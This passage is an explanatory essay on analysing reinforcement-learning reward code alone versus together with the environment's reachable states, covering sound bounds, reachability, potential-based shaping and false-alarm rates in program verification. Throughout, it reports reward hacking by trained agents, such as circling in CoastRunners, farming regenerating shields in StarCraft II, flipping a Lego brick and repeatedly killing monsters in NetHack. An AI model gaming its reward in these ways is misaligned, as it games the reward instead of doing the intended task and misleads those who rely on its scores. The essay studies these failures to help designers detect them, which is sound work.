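# Checking reward code alone or together with the states its environment can reach

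## What does it mean to check reward code alone, and what does that leave out?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program being trained, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that earns more total reward. In most research the environment is also software, such as a physics simulator, a video game or a sandbox where the agent can run commands. Very often the reward comes from software too. A programmer writes reward code, which takes in what just happened and returns a score. Engineers can examine this code like any other program before an agent trains on it, but it is much less obvious how much of the environment they have to examine along with it.

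A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment. For a simulated robot, that means the position and velocity of every joint. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as applying a torque to a motor, and a *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) writes the reward as R(s, a, s′), a number that depends on the state before the action, the action, and the state after it. Reward code that depends on earlier steps also fits this form if the state includes whatever the code stores about them.

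Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, the introductory guide to a popular Python library of training environments, shows how one function, step(), connects these pieces in practice. The training program passes an action to step(), the simulator advances by one tick, and step() returns the reward along with what the agent can now observe. The simulator determines what happens and the reward code scores the result, but it is easy to treat them as one thing because they may sit a few lines apart in the same file.

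Training an agent against reward code can lead to reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, defines this as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. In the best-known case, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the in-game score as the reward. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

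Dharna and colleagues sort such cases into reward flaws and environment flaws. A *reward flaw* is an error in what the reward code rewards, which an agent can exploit while the environment works as intended. An *environment flaw* is a bug, omission or leak in the environment that lets an agent earn reward by unintended means, even if the reward code is reasonable. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task. They class CoastRunners as a reward flaw, for example, but doubt that the agent would have circled forever on a track without the lagoon. They conclude that "one cannot just analyze the reward function alone". Read literally, that is too strong, because tools exist for analysing reward code alone, but it is hard to know what their results mean.

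### Bounds that hold for every input

*Static analysis* is reasoning about what a program can do without running it. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) dates its use in compilers to the early 1960s and gives examples of questions it can answer, such as whether a line can ever divide by zero, or what the lowest and highest values of a variable can be. The highest value matters for reward code because a surprisingly large maximum may be a sign of something an agent could exploit. Testing cannot establish that maximum, because it runs the program only on chosen inputs, while a static analysis can cover every input at once.

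An engineer can check reward code in two ways. An *isolated analysis* covers every input the code could accept, without a model of the environment. A *closed-loop analysis* includes the environment and covers only the states that an agent can bring about.

A toy case shows how far apart the answers can be. A block slides on a straight track that runs from −10 to 10 metres. A motor pushes it left or right, friction slows it, and the simulator advances in steps of 0.01 seconds. The reward is the change in position over one step, divided by 0.01:

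$$r = \frac{x' - x}{0.01}$$

Here x is the position before the step and x′ is the position after it, so the reward is the block's average velocity over the step, in metres per second. The designer chose the motor and the friction to keep the block's speed, and therefore the reward, at or below 5.

Now suppose an engineer has only the reward code and the two ends of the track. The largest possible x′ is 10 and the smallest possible x is −10, so the difference is at most 20. Checking the code alone therefore gives an upper bound of 20 / 0.01 = 2,000, which is 400 times the intended maximum.

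The reward code for Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, a simulated two-legged runner, is much like this. The reward is the runner's forward displacement divided by the time between actions (0.05 seconds by default), minus a small penalty for large torques. The track has no ends. The declared range for every position and velocity runs from minus infinity to infinity, so an engineer can't use these ranges to put a finite bound on the reward.

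The block's 2,000 is a *sound bound*, meaning that no input the analysis covers can produce a larger value. A sound bound may still be looser than necessary. The calculation above tracked only the minimum and maximum of each quantity, which Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* gives as a classic way of representing sets of values inside an analyser. For the block, this method gives an exact bound, because x = −10 and x′ = 10 produce 2,000. But if a program contains the expression x − x, with x between −10 and 10, the method gives a range from −20 to 20 even though the value is always zero, because minima and maxima don't record that both terms are the same number. That range is an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every possible case and perhaps some impossible ones.

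Analysts put up with over-approximation because no method can answer such questions exactly for every program. Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that all non-trivial questions about the behaviour of programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case. For rewards the reason is easy to construct. Take any program P that needs no input. Write reward code that accepts a whole number n, simulates P for n steps, and returns 1,000,000 if P has finished by then and 0 if it has not. This reward code always finishes. Its largest reward over all inputs is 1,000,000 if P eventually halts, and 0 if P runs forever. A tool that found the exact maximum for arbitrary reward code would thus decide whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. (Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could try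 every input. Two positions stored as 64-bit numbers already make about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs.)

The proof rules out exact answers for all programs, but not cautious ones. Møller and Schwartzbach describe an analyser that answers either "yes, definitely" or "maybe", and is sound as long as it never gives a wrong "yes". For a maximum, the cautious answer is a number that might be too high. The reward code built around P can return only 0 or 1,000,000, so 1,000,000 is a sound bound, and the analyser can report it without finding out whether P halts. Infinity would be a sound but useless bound for any reward code, so the engineering effort goes into finding bounds tight enough to use.

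### The states that an agent can reach

The block earns 2,000 only by crossing the whole track in a hundredth of a second. The reward code does not rule this out. It assumes that its two positions come from consecutive moments of a working simulator. This assumption is a *precondition*, a condition on the inputs that a program relies on without checking. Whether an agent can violate it depends on the environment.

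To find out what an agent can bring about, begin with the set of allowed starting states. Add every state that one allowed action can produce from a state already in the set. Do the same with the enlarged set, and keep going. In symbols, with S₀ for the starting states:

$$R_0 = S_0$$

$$R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \{\, s' : \text{some allowed action in some } s \in R_k \text{ can produce } s' \,\}$$

The *reachable set* R consists of everything in R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on. When transitions are random, Skalse and colleagues count any next state with a probability above zero as possible.

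A state of the block consists of its position and velocity. Suppose the block starts at rest in the middle of the track. If the speed limit holds, it moves at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 metres per step. After k steps it is within 0.05k metres of the centre, so it needs at least 200 steps to reach either end. It can eventually reach both ends, so a list of reachable positions would include −10 and 10 and leave the bound at 2,000. But reward code reads a state, an action and a next state, and the agent has to be able to produce the whole triple, called a transition. Skalse and colleagues define a reachable transition as one that belongs to some possible sequence of steps from an initial state. In the simulator as designed, no such sequence contains a step from −10 to 10.

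The two maxima now have exact definitions. Let X be the set of all triples that the reward code could accept, and T the set of reachable transitions. Then

$$M_{\text{all}} = \max_{(s,a,s') \in X} r(s,a,s'), \qquad M_{\text{reach}} = \max_{(s,a,s') \in T} r(s,a,s')$$

Every transition in T is also in X, so the maximum over T cannot exceed the maximum over X, and M_reach ≤ M_all. (If there is no largest value, the same holds for the least upper bound.) For the block as designed, M_reach is at most 5 and M_all is 2,000. The two can also be equal. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, where the agent pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole, the reward is 1 for every step taken. Both maxima are therefore 1, and modelling the cart would not give an engineer a tighter bound on the reward per step.

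Cart Pole also shows why the reachable states shouldn't be inferred from the declared ranges. The declared cart position runs from −4.8 to 4.8, but the episode ends once the cart leaves the range from −2.4 to 2.4. The declared pole angle extends to 24 degrees either way, but the episode ends beyond 12. Both velocities have infinite declared ranges, although every episode starts with all four quantities between −0.05 and 0.05.

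Finding the exact reachable set is undecidable in general, as is finding the exact maximum. Zuleger (2012) notes in lecture slides on program analysis that a program's reachable states are not computable in general, and that a sound analysis computes a superset of them. Control engineers have a similar problem with physical systems, and most of their methods aim to over-approximate the reachable set, according to *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024). A superset of the reachable transitions is enough for a sound bound. If it contains all of T and lies within X, the largest reward over it is between M_reach and M_all. For a realistic simulator, though, even a usable superset can be very hard to compute.

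One way to get such a superset is to prove an *invariant*, a condition that holds in every reachable state. The block's designer has in mind the invariant "the speed never exceeds 5". If an engineer proves it, and also proves that the simulator changes the position only by velocity times time step, the bound drops from 2,000 to 5 without anyone having to list the reachable states. Both proofs must be about the simulator as implemented, because if a glitch can throw the block further in a single step, that larger jump is reachable too.

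### False alarms and missed hacks

Checking reward code alone can produce a *false alarm*, a warning about an input that no agent can bring about. The figure of 2,000 is a false alarm if the block's simulator works as designed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the underlying point about reward models, which are neural networks that learn from human feedback to give rewards. An attacker can usually feed an ordinary neural network any input, but an agent that wants to fool its reward model has to find a way to make the deceptive input occur in its environment.

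Skalse and colleagues describe a class of changes to a reward function that keep the expected reward of every action in every state the same. They note that the rewards for impossible transitions can change arbitrarily within that class, which shows how little impossible inputs matter to training. For example, if the block's reward code had an extra line that gave 1,000,000 for any single step longer than 15 metres, every policy would earn the same reward as before in the simulator as designed, but the bound found by checking the code alone would rise from 2,000 to 1,000,000.

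The opposite error is a *missed hack*, a real exploit that the analysis fails to detect. In CoastRunners each target is worth a modest number of points, so an engineer who calculated the largest reward for a single step would get a correct and unremarkable figure. The exploit depends on two facts about the environment, that the targets reappear and that three of them are close together in a lagoon. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case from a StarCraft II benchmark, where the designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. One of the game's races has shields that regenerate, and the agents learned to hold off from killing those enemies, let the shields recover, and hit them again. Someone who read only the rule "reward for damage" would have no reason to expect this.

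A bound that is far too high can miss a hack. If a glitch moved the block at 300 metres per second, the agent would collect a reward of 300, sixty times the intended maximum. A monitor that raised an alarm only above 2,000 would not detect this.

Researchers who verify trained policies make the same distinction. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise methods, which check a single decision over a set of inputs independently of the environment, from multi-step methods, which follow the policy and the environment together over time. Step-wise tools are more mature and scale better, but a policy can pass a check at every step and still end in an unsafe state because small errors compound over a long run.

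An engineer who finds a worrying reward value still needs to know which inputs an agent can reach, and whether a high reward it can reach is deserved. Closed-loop analysis can answer the first question, but it can't answer the second unless somebody supplies a statement of what the designer wanted. For example, a flawless closed-loop analysis of CoastRunners would show that circling in the lagoon scores more than finishing the course, but not that the boat ought to finish.

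That judgement can be hard to write down. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. The agent reached that state by ordinary means, and the reward code worked as written. The paper compares this with Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. Both were unexpected ways of scoring well, and Krakovna and colleagues place them on one spectrum, with no objective way to tell the bad kind from the good. For the Lego task, they can still name two conditions that the designers left out: the red block's top face should be above its bottom face, and its bottom face should line up with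 the top of the blue block.

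## What can be established about a reward function without knowing its environment?

Some facts about reward code hold in any environment. The simplest is a limit on the values it can return. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Their most detailed reward code returns 1 for a finished stack. Otherwise, it returns between 0.25 and 0.5 if the first brick is more than a set height above the table, 0.125 if the fingers are around the brick, and up to 0.125 for approaching it. The variable amounts depend on a distance d through the term 1 − tanh²(wd), where w is a constant. This term lies between 0 and 1 for any distance because tanh² does, so no input can raise the reward above 1.

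Nothing in that proof concerns arms, bricks or tables. The bound still holds if a new version of the simulator changes the friction, or if a bug drops the brick through the table. (A position that comes out as "not a number", the value computers use for undefined results, would need a separate check.)

The bound also helps interpret training results. An episode lasts 150 steps, so its total reward cannot exceed 150, and an arm that never stacks the bricks collects at most 0.5 × 150 = 75. Popov and colleagues report that policies with an average total above 100 stack reliably. Part of this follows from the reward code. If n steps earn 1 and the rest earn at most 0.5, a total above 100 requires n + 0.5(150 − n) > 100, so n > 50. In any episode with a total above 100, the brick was therefore in the stacked position, as the code defines it, for more than 50 steps, whatever the physics.

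### Looking for inputs that score too well

A search over all inputs can also expose a reward flaw directly. While designing their rewards, Popov and colleagues found that the arm would flip the brick over, because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on it. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the code used the bottom face.

Suppose both bricks have height h, and ignore the studs. Let c be the height of the red brick's centre above the table and φ its tilt, with 0° for upright and 180° for upside down. The centre of its bottom face is then at height

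$$z = c - \frac{h}{2}\cos\varphi$$

| Position of the red brick | c | φ | Height of bottom face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | h/2 | 0° | 0 |
| Upright on the blue brick | 3h/2 | 0° | h |
| Upside down on the table | h/2 | 180° | h |

A reward proportional to z is therefore the same for flipping the brick as for stacking it, and flipping is much easier.

A useful search here is for inputs that score at least h, as a finished stack does, while the brick's top face is below its bottom face. A solver can find the flipped brick from the formula, without a model of the arm, but the engineer has to supply the condition about the faces and recognise that a robot arm can turn a brick over. Searching for the highest score would be less useful, because the height z grows with c without limit, so the best input is a brick floating far above the table.

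The final reward code tests for a stack by comparing a point near the centre of the first brick with a point just above the second. The code alone shows that an upside-down brick in the right place would also count as stacked, because it never checks the first brick's orientation. Finding out whether the arm could balance a brick that way requires the simulator.

### Shaping that is safe in every environment

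The smaller amounts for reaching and grasping are an example of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for progress so that the agent can learn from them before it can complete the task. Popov and colleagues needed shaping because their agents did not learn the full task when only the finished stack was rewarded and both bricks started on the table. But shaping can also lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

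Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe from this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher nearer the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected total reward. If F has this form, adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in every environment and for every original reward. Otherwise, as *Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem, there is an environment and an original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it.

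A small example, with numbers based on one in Klassen's slides, shows the difference. An agent moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C either back to A or to a goal that ends the episode. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move to the goal, which gives 100, with no discounting (γ = 1). To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 to each of two moves, A to B and B to C. The designer could instead use potentials of 0, 3 and 6 for A, B and C, and 0 for the goal.

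| Move | Original reward | With plain bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to C | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| C to A | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| C to goal | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| **One full lap** | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| **A to B to C to goal** | 98 | 104 | 98 |

With the plain bonus, 35 laps earn 105, already more than going straight to the goal. With the potentials, moving from C to A subtracts an extra 6, which cancels the two bonuses, so a lap loses 3 as it did originally.

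The γ in the formula matters when the learner discounts. With γ = 0.9, the extra rewards around the ring are 2.7, 2.4 and −6, and their discounted sum is 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0. If a programmer forgot the γ and used the plain differences 3, 3 and −6, the first lap would have a small positive total of 3 + 2.7 − 4.86 = 0.84.

The proof that potentials are safe generalises this cancellation. Over an episode of T steps, every potential except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

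$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first term on the right shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot affect because it does not choose its starting state. Skalse and colleagues note that every policy's expected total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies stays the same.

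In episodes that do end, the final potential could make one ending more attractive than another. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which credits the point to Grześ (2017), therefore requires a potential of zero in every terminal state. A time limit can still cut an episode off in a non-terminal state. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) bounds the leftover potential in that case. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, it is at most 0.99³²⁴, or about 4 percent, of the largest potential.

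For the other half of the theorem, suppose that F does not have the potential form. Pick an end state g, after which no more reward follows, and try the potential Φ(s) = −F(s, g), with Φ(g) = 0. Since no potential works, this one must fail for some pair of states u and v, which means that

$$F(u,v)+\gamma F(v,g)\neq F(u,g)$$

The left side is the extra reward for going from u to the end by way of v, and the right side is the extra reward for going directly. Call the gap between them d. Now build an environment in which the agent starts at u and can choose only between these two routes. Make the original reward d/2 for the first step of the route with the smaller extra reward, and zero everywhere else. That route was better by d/2 before shaping and is worse by d/2 afterwards, so the optimal policy has changed. (This sketch leaves out extra rewards that depend on the action, and steps that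 stay in the same state.)

An engineer can thus check the form of F and get a guarantee that holds in every possible environment, but the guarantee does not cover how fast an agent learns. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning by any amount and steer exploration away from useful states.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example from a navigation task with lava, where the potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. For an agent halfway there, the best step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5 because the potential jumps to zero when the episode ends. The discounted shaping rewards still sum to 1 over the episode, whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. Someone checking single steps would probably report the 0.5 as a flaw, but by the theorem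 it cannot change the optimal policy.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the classical guarantee applies to a fixed potential, while many current methods change their guidance during training. Extensions of the guarantee cover changing potentials, but not arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

### Why a failed test may be harmless

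Reward code that fails this test is unsafe in some environment, but that may not be the one the agent trains in. Ng and colleagues wrote that other kinds of extra reward may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment.

If the ring is a one-way track, with no move from C back to A, the agent can collect each bonus of 3 only once. The plain bonus then has the potential form on the remaining moves, with potentials of −6, −3 and 0 for A, B and C, and 0 for the goal. The differences are 3, 3 and 0, which match what the code adds. If the move from C to A exists, the same potentials give a difference of −6 for it, but the code adds 0. The reward code is the same in both cases, so whether the bonus is safe depends on whether the environment allows that move.

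In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) generalize this kind of partial knowledge to any case where an engineer knows nothing about the dynamics except that certain transitions are impossible. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent's environment.) The extra reward then needs the potential form only on the remaining transitions. They prove that no other form is safe in every environment that fits this knowledge, as long as the agent could have separate actions for reaching different next states. Reward code that failed the original test can therefore pass once some transitions are ruled out, but the engineer has to be right that they are impossible.

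Potential-based shaping gives the same total for every endless run from the same start. The Lego reward code gives more to an arm that holds the brick than to one that ignores it, so it fails the test, but agents trained with it still learned to stack. Popov and colleagues say that shaping typically changes the optimal solution and that the effect can be benign, but they also saw failures. In one, the agent did not stack the bricks because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

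Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition for a single known environment. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old reward R₁ if and only if there is a function Ψ for which every state s and action a satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. Here Ψ(s) is the most that an agent can expect to earn from s onwards under the new reward. The condition allows many changes that are not potential-based, such as lowering the reward for an action that was already a bad choice. But the average on the left runs over the next states that the environment produces, so nobody can check it from the reward code alone.

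### Rewards for things that never happen

Isolated analysis has a limit in the other direction too. As with the sliding block's bonus for a step of more than 15 metres, a reward for a transition that occurs in no possible episode cannot change any policy's expected total. Skalse and colleagues prove that there are only two ways to change a reward function while keeping the total of every possible endless run the same. One is to change the rewards of unreachable transitions, and the other is potential shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state. (A programmer can also combine them.)

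Even so, it would be risky to ignore an alarm about an unreachable transition permanently, because the simulator may change. Skalse and colleagues consider two reward functions that give the same expected reward for every action in every state of one environment. They show that in a second environment, the two can differ by any amount wherever the transition probabilities differ from those in the first. They are concerned with rewards learned in simulation and then used in the real world, but the mathematics also applies to hand-written code after a simulator update. After such an update, a reward that never mattered can start to determine what the agent learns, but the bound of 1 on the Lego reward still holds.

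### Ordinary rewards, collected again and again

Agents maximise the total reward over an episode, which can far exceed a bound on the reward for one step. If the reward at each step is at most M, the total over T steps is at most TM. With a discount factor γ below 1, the discounted total is at most M/(1 − γ) even if the episode never ends, or 100M when γ = 0.99.

These limits can be very loose. For the sliding block with reward (x′ − x)/0.01, the largest reward for one step was 2,000 over all inputs, so an episode of 200 steps has a limit of 400,000. But each step starts where the previous one ended, so the intermediate positions cancel and the undiscounted total is 100 times the distance between start and finish. A block that starts in the middle of the track can collect at most 1,000, however long the episode, and it earns exactly that if it finishes at the right-hand end. A glitch that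 threw it across the track in one step would not raise this maximum. The bound requires only that the simulator keeps the block on the track and does not move it between steps.

The CoastRunners reward has no such cancellation. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game gives no direct reward for progress around the course. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each target is worth p points, the course has 30 of them, and one circle in the lagoon takes 100 steps and hits three. A boat that follows the course once collects at most 30p, while a circling boat collects 3p every 100 steps and overtakes it after 1,000 steps. By then the bound for the whole episode, at one target per step, is 1,000p. The circling boat has collected only about 30p, so checking its reward against the bound for each step or for the episode would not reveal the problem. The real agent's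 20 percent lead over human players would not have looked impossible either.

The test for potential-based shaping would have flagged the reward in CoastRunners. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward that is not potential-based and that changed the optimal policy to going in circles. But the theorem compares a shaped reward with an original one, and in CoastRunners the points were the whole reward. If the designers had only replaced the points with a potential-based reward, every policy would have earned the same total and the agent would have had nothing to learn from. They would also have needed to add a reward for finishing the race.

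The same alarm would have been raised for a version of the game in which targets never reappear, because the reward code would be identical. Circling the lagoon keeps earning reward only if the targets reappear. Any analysis that takes only the reward code as its input must give the same answer for both versions, so it either misses the hack in the first or raises a false alarm about circling in the second. Dharna and colleagues give the example of rewarding a player for collecting items along a path. This seems a reasonable way to encourage progress, but if the items respawn, the player can keep collecting them without advancing. They are right that analysing the reward function alone is not enough for exploits of this kind.

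They report similar behaviour from a 2021 competition in NetHack, a dungeon game whose aim is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters. Another agent, playing Pokémon Red, earned a reward for each screen that looked new. It settled near animated water and flowers, which kept producing slightly different screens. The developer fixed this in the reward code by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

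Reward code can also limit repeated rewards by recording which ones it has already given. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) contrasts bonuses that repeat at every step, which can make longer episodes score higher, with bonuses for reaching a milestone once. One-time bonuses cannot accumulate, though they can still change which behaviour scores best. If the CoastRunners reward code kept a fixed list of N targets and gave p points only for the first hit on each, the total from targets could not exceed Np in any environment, even one where targets reappeared. If there were no penalties or discounting, adding a reward larger than Np for finishing would guarantee that every run that finished scored more than every run that did not. An engineer could prove this from the reward code alone, but only for finishing as the code detects it. A boat that triggered the finish signal without completing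 the course would get the same reward.

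## Why do bounds over all inputs raise false alarms?

A proof that holds in every environment covers inputs that the reward code accepts but the actual environment never produces, so its bound can be too high. For the sliding block, for example, such a proof gives a bound of 2,000, while the simulator as designed allows only 5. For the Lego reward, the bound is exact, because a finished stack earns the maximum of 1. An input can be impossible because one variable has a value it never takes, several variables have values that never occur together, or two possible states are never one step apart.

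### Inputs that no agent can produce

For example, a simulated leg might have a knee that can bend by at most 1 radian (about 57 degrees) before it hits a mechanical stop. To encourage high steps, the reward code gives 3 points per radian of bend. The program stores angles as numbers from −π to π, so the bound over all inputs is 3π, or about 9.4 points, which would require the knee to bend by 180 degrees. The reward code doesn't rule that out, because the stop is part of the description of the robot's body. With the stop in place, an agent can earn at most 3 points.

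Now suppose the reward code reads a contact flag c, which is 1 when the foot touches the ground and 0 otherwise, and the height h of the foot, from 0 to 1 metre:

$$r = c + 2h$$

The robot can put its foot down (c = 1) and can lift it by a metre (h = 1). Together these values would give a reward of 3, but the foot would have to touch the ground while a metre above it. On flat ground, a working simulator sets c to 1 only when h = 0, so the reward is 1 with the foot down and at most 2 with it raised. The ranges of c and h are already exact, so refining them wouldn't help.

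Directions cause the same trouble. A designer might reward a robot for facing its goal by taking the dot product of two unit vectors, the direction u in which it faces and the direction g of the goal:

$$r = u_1g_1 + u_2g_2 + u_3g_3$$

The reward is the dot product of two three-dimensional unit vectors, so it is at most 1. Each component lies between −1 and 1. If all six components could be 1 at once, the reward would be 3, but a vector whose components are all 1 has length √3 (about 1.73), not 1.

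The block's jump from −10 to 10 is an impossible transition between two reachable positions. Such transitions can easily outnumber the possible ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. At least 10,000 transitions between squares are conceivable, but the agent can make fewer than 400 of them.

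A sharper analysis of the reward code would not remove any of these alarms, because the code does return the reported values. It returns 9.4 for the knee at 180 degrees, 3 for the raised foot with its flag set, 3 for the two overlong vectors and 2,000 for the jump. A sharper analysis would help with an expression such as x − x, where the reported range includes values that the code never returns. Here, a sound analysis can't report less. If it reported 1 for the dot product, it would be wrong about an environment in which someone had forgotten to scale the vectors to length 1. Lowering these bounds requires facts about the environment, namely the knee's stop, the rule for setting the flag, the scaling of the vectors and the block's top speed.

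### Alarm counts from ordinary software

Software engineers have the same problem when they check one part of a program without the rest. *Symbolic execution* runs a program on symbols instead of particular numbers, so one run covers every input that would follow the same path. It normally starts at the beginning of the program, but Ramos and Engler (2015), in *Under-Constrained Symbolic Execution*, started it at individual functions deep inside large programs and put almost no restrictions on their inputs. Galois' *Under-Constrained Symbolic Execution with Crucible*, which introduces a later tool of this kind, describes the freedom to start at any function as both the technique's greatest strength and its fundamental limitation.

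Ramos and Engler tested 811 patches to BIND, which looks up internet addresses, and OpenSSL, which encrypts connections. Both programs are security-critical and have about 400,000 lines of code, and each patch changed a single function. Their tool ran each function before and after the patch and reported errors that occurred only in the patched version. This comparison suppresses many false alarms, because both versions usually crash on the same illegal input. The tool still produced 2,446 reports for BIND, of which 3 were real, and 1,423 for OpenSSL, of which 5 were real, so about 99.8 percent of the reports were false.

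Ramos and Engler attribute the false alarms to missing preconditions, mostly of three types that closely match the robot examples. The first type limits the legal inputs to a function, such as a pointer that must not be null. The second describes how the parts of a data structure fit together. The third limits the order in which values may occur, as with a counter that only goes up.

In one BIND data structure, a block of memory sits next to a number giving its length. The tool treated the two as unrelated, so it tried lengths greater than the block's size and reported hundreds of reads past the end. One line stating that the length never exceeds the block's size removed 623 error reports, about 7.5 percent of everything the tool reported for BIND. About 400 lines of such statements removed 42 percent of the reports of new errors in BIND, while 60 lines for OpenSSL removed just under 10 percent.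 Ramos and Engler then kept only the errors that were certain to occur given the checks made by the function itself and its callers. That left 60 reports, including all 8 real ones.

The share of reports that are false depends heavily on the program and the kind of error. In a separate search for memory leaks, without added preconditions, only 3 of 138 reports for BIND were false, compared with about 90 percent of 272 reports for OpenSSL.

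A tool can guess preconditions so that engineers don't have to write them. Das, Lahiri and colleagues, in *Angelic Verification*, describe ordinary verifiers as demonic because they assume the worst about every unknown input. For each alarm, their own tool looks for an acceptable assumption about the unknowns that would make the alarm go away, and it reports the alarm only if it finds none. An acceptable assumption is short and doesn't make any of the programmer's code pointless. For example, if a function checks whether a pointer is null, the tool may not assume that the pointer is never null.

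The test used 18 pairs, each made up of a Windows driver and a rule it should obey. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, which comes with detailed models of the drivers' environment, had found defects in 13 of the pairs.

| What the tool assumed about the environment | Reports | False alarms | Missed defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 25 | 5 |
| Any acceptable assumption that removes an alarm | 9 | 0 | 4 |
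| The same, with a small model of how Windows calls the driver | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing removed all 25 false alarms, but it also hid real defects. Das and colleagues give a simplified example. A driver releases a lock twice, acquires it once, and then checks that the number of locks it holds is above zero. If it started with d locks, it now has d − 1, so the check passes whenever d is greater than 1. Without a model of the environment, the tool can assume that d is greater than 1 and report nothing. But Windows starts the driver with d = 0, so the count is −1 and the check fails. The small model fixed this by supplying the starting value.

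In a second test, Das and colleagues looked for uses of null pointers in 321,000 lines of Windows code. Assuming the worst produced 396 reports, most of them false. Guessing produced 104, of which 11 were false. Five were due to missing models of library routines, and the other six to a bug in the program that translated the code for analysis. *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* (Lahiri, Lal and colleagues, 2020) describes bringing the method into Microsoft's own tool.

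A sharper analyser removes false alarms once someone has supplied the facts about the environment. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first presented in 2003) describes the analyser now known as Astrée. Blanchet and colleagues applied it to 132,000 lines of control software that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they treated every alarm as false in principle. They reduced the alarms from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 for some versions of the program, by making the analyser track more relationships between variables. For example, Astrée simplifies x − 0.2x to 0.8x before it calculates a range, which avoids the kind of error that arises with x − x.

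But Astrée also needs information that is not in the program. Its users declare the range of values that each of a few hardware registers can deliver, and the longest time the system will run without a restart. The time limit matters because the software counts external events, and a counter that keeps rising eventually overflows. Blanchet and colleagues report that a simple analysis raised many false warnings about such overflows. Suppose the software runs 100 cycles per second and adds at most 1 to a counter per cycle. A signed 32-bit counter can hold 2,147,483,647, so it could overflow after about 249 days. If the machine never runs for more than ten hours at a time, the counter stays at or below 3.6 million. The analyser that raised the 1,200 alarms already used the time limit, so the later improvement was in addition to any gain from that limit.

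### Comparing rewards over impossible transitions

The closest evidence about rewards comes from research on comparing two reward functions, for instance a learned one with the one its designers intended. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, which compares them without training an agent. It first puts each reward function R into a standard form that removes potential-based shaping:

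$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

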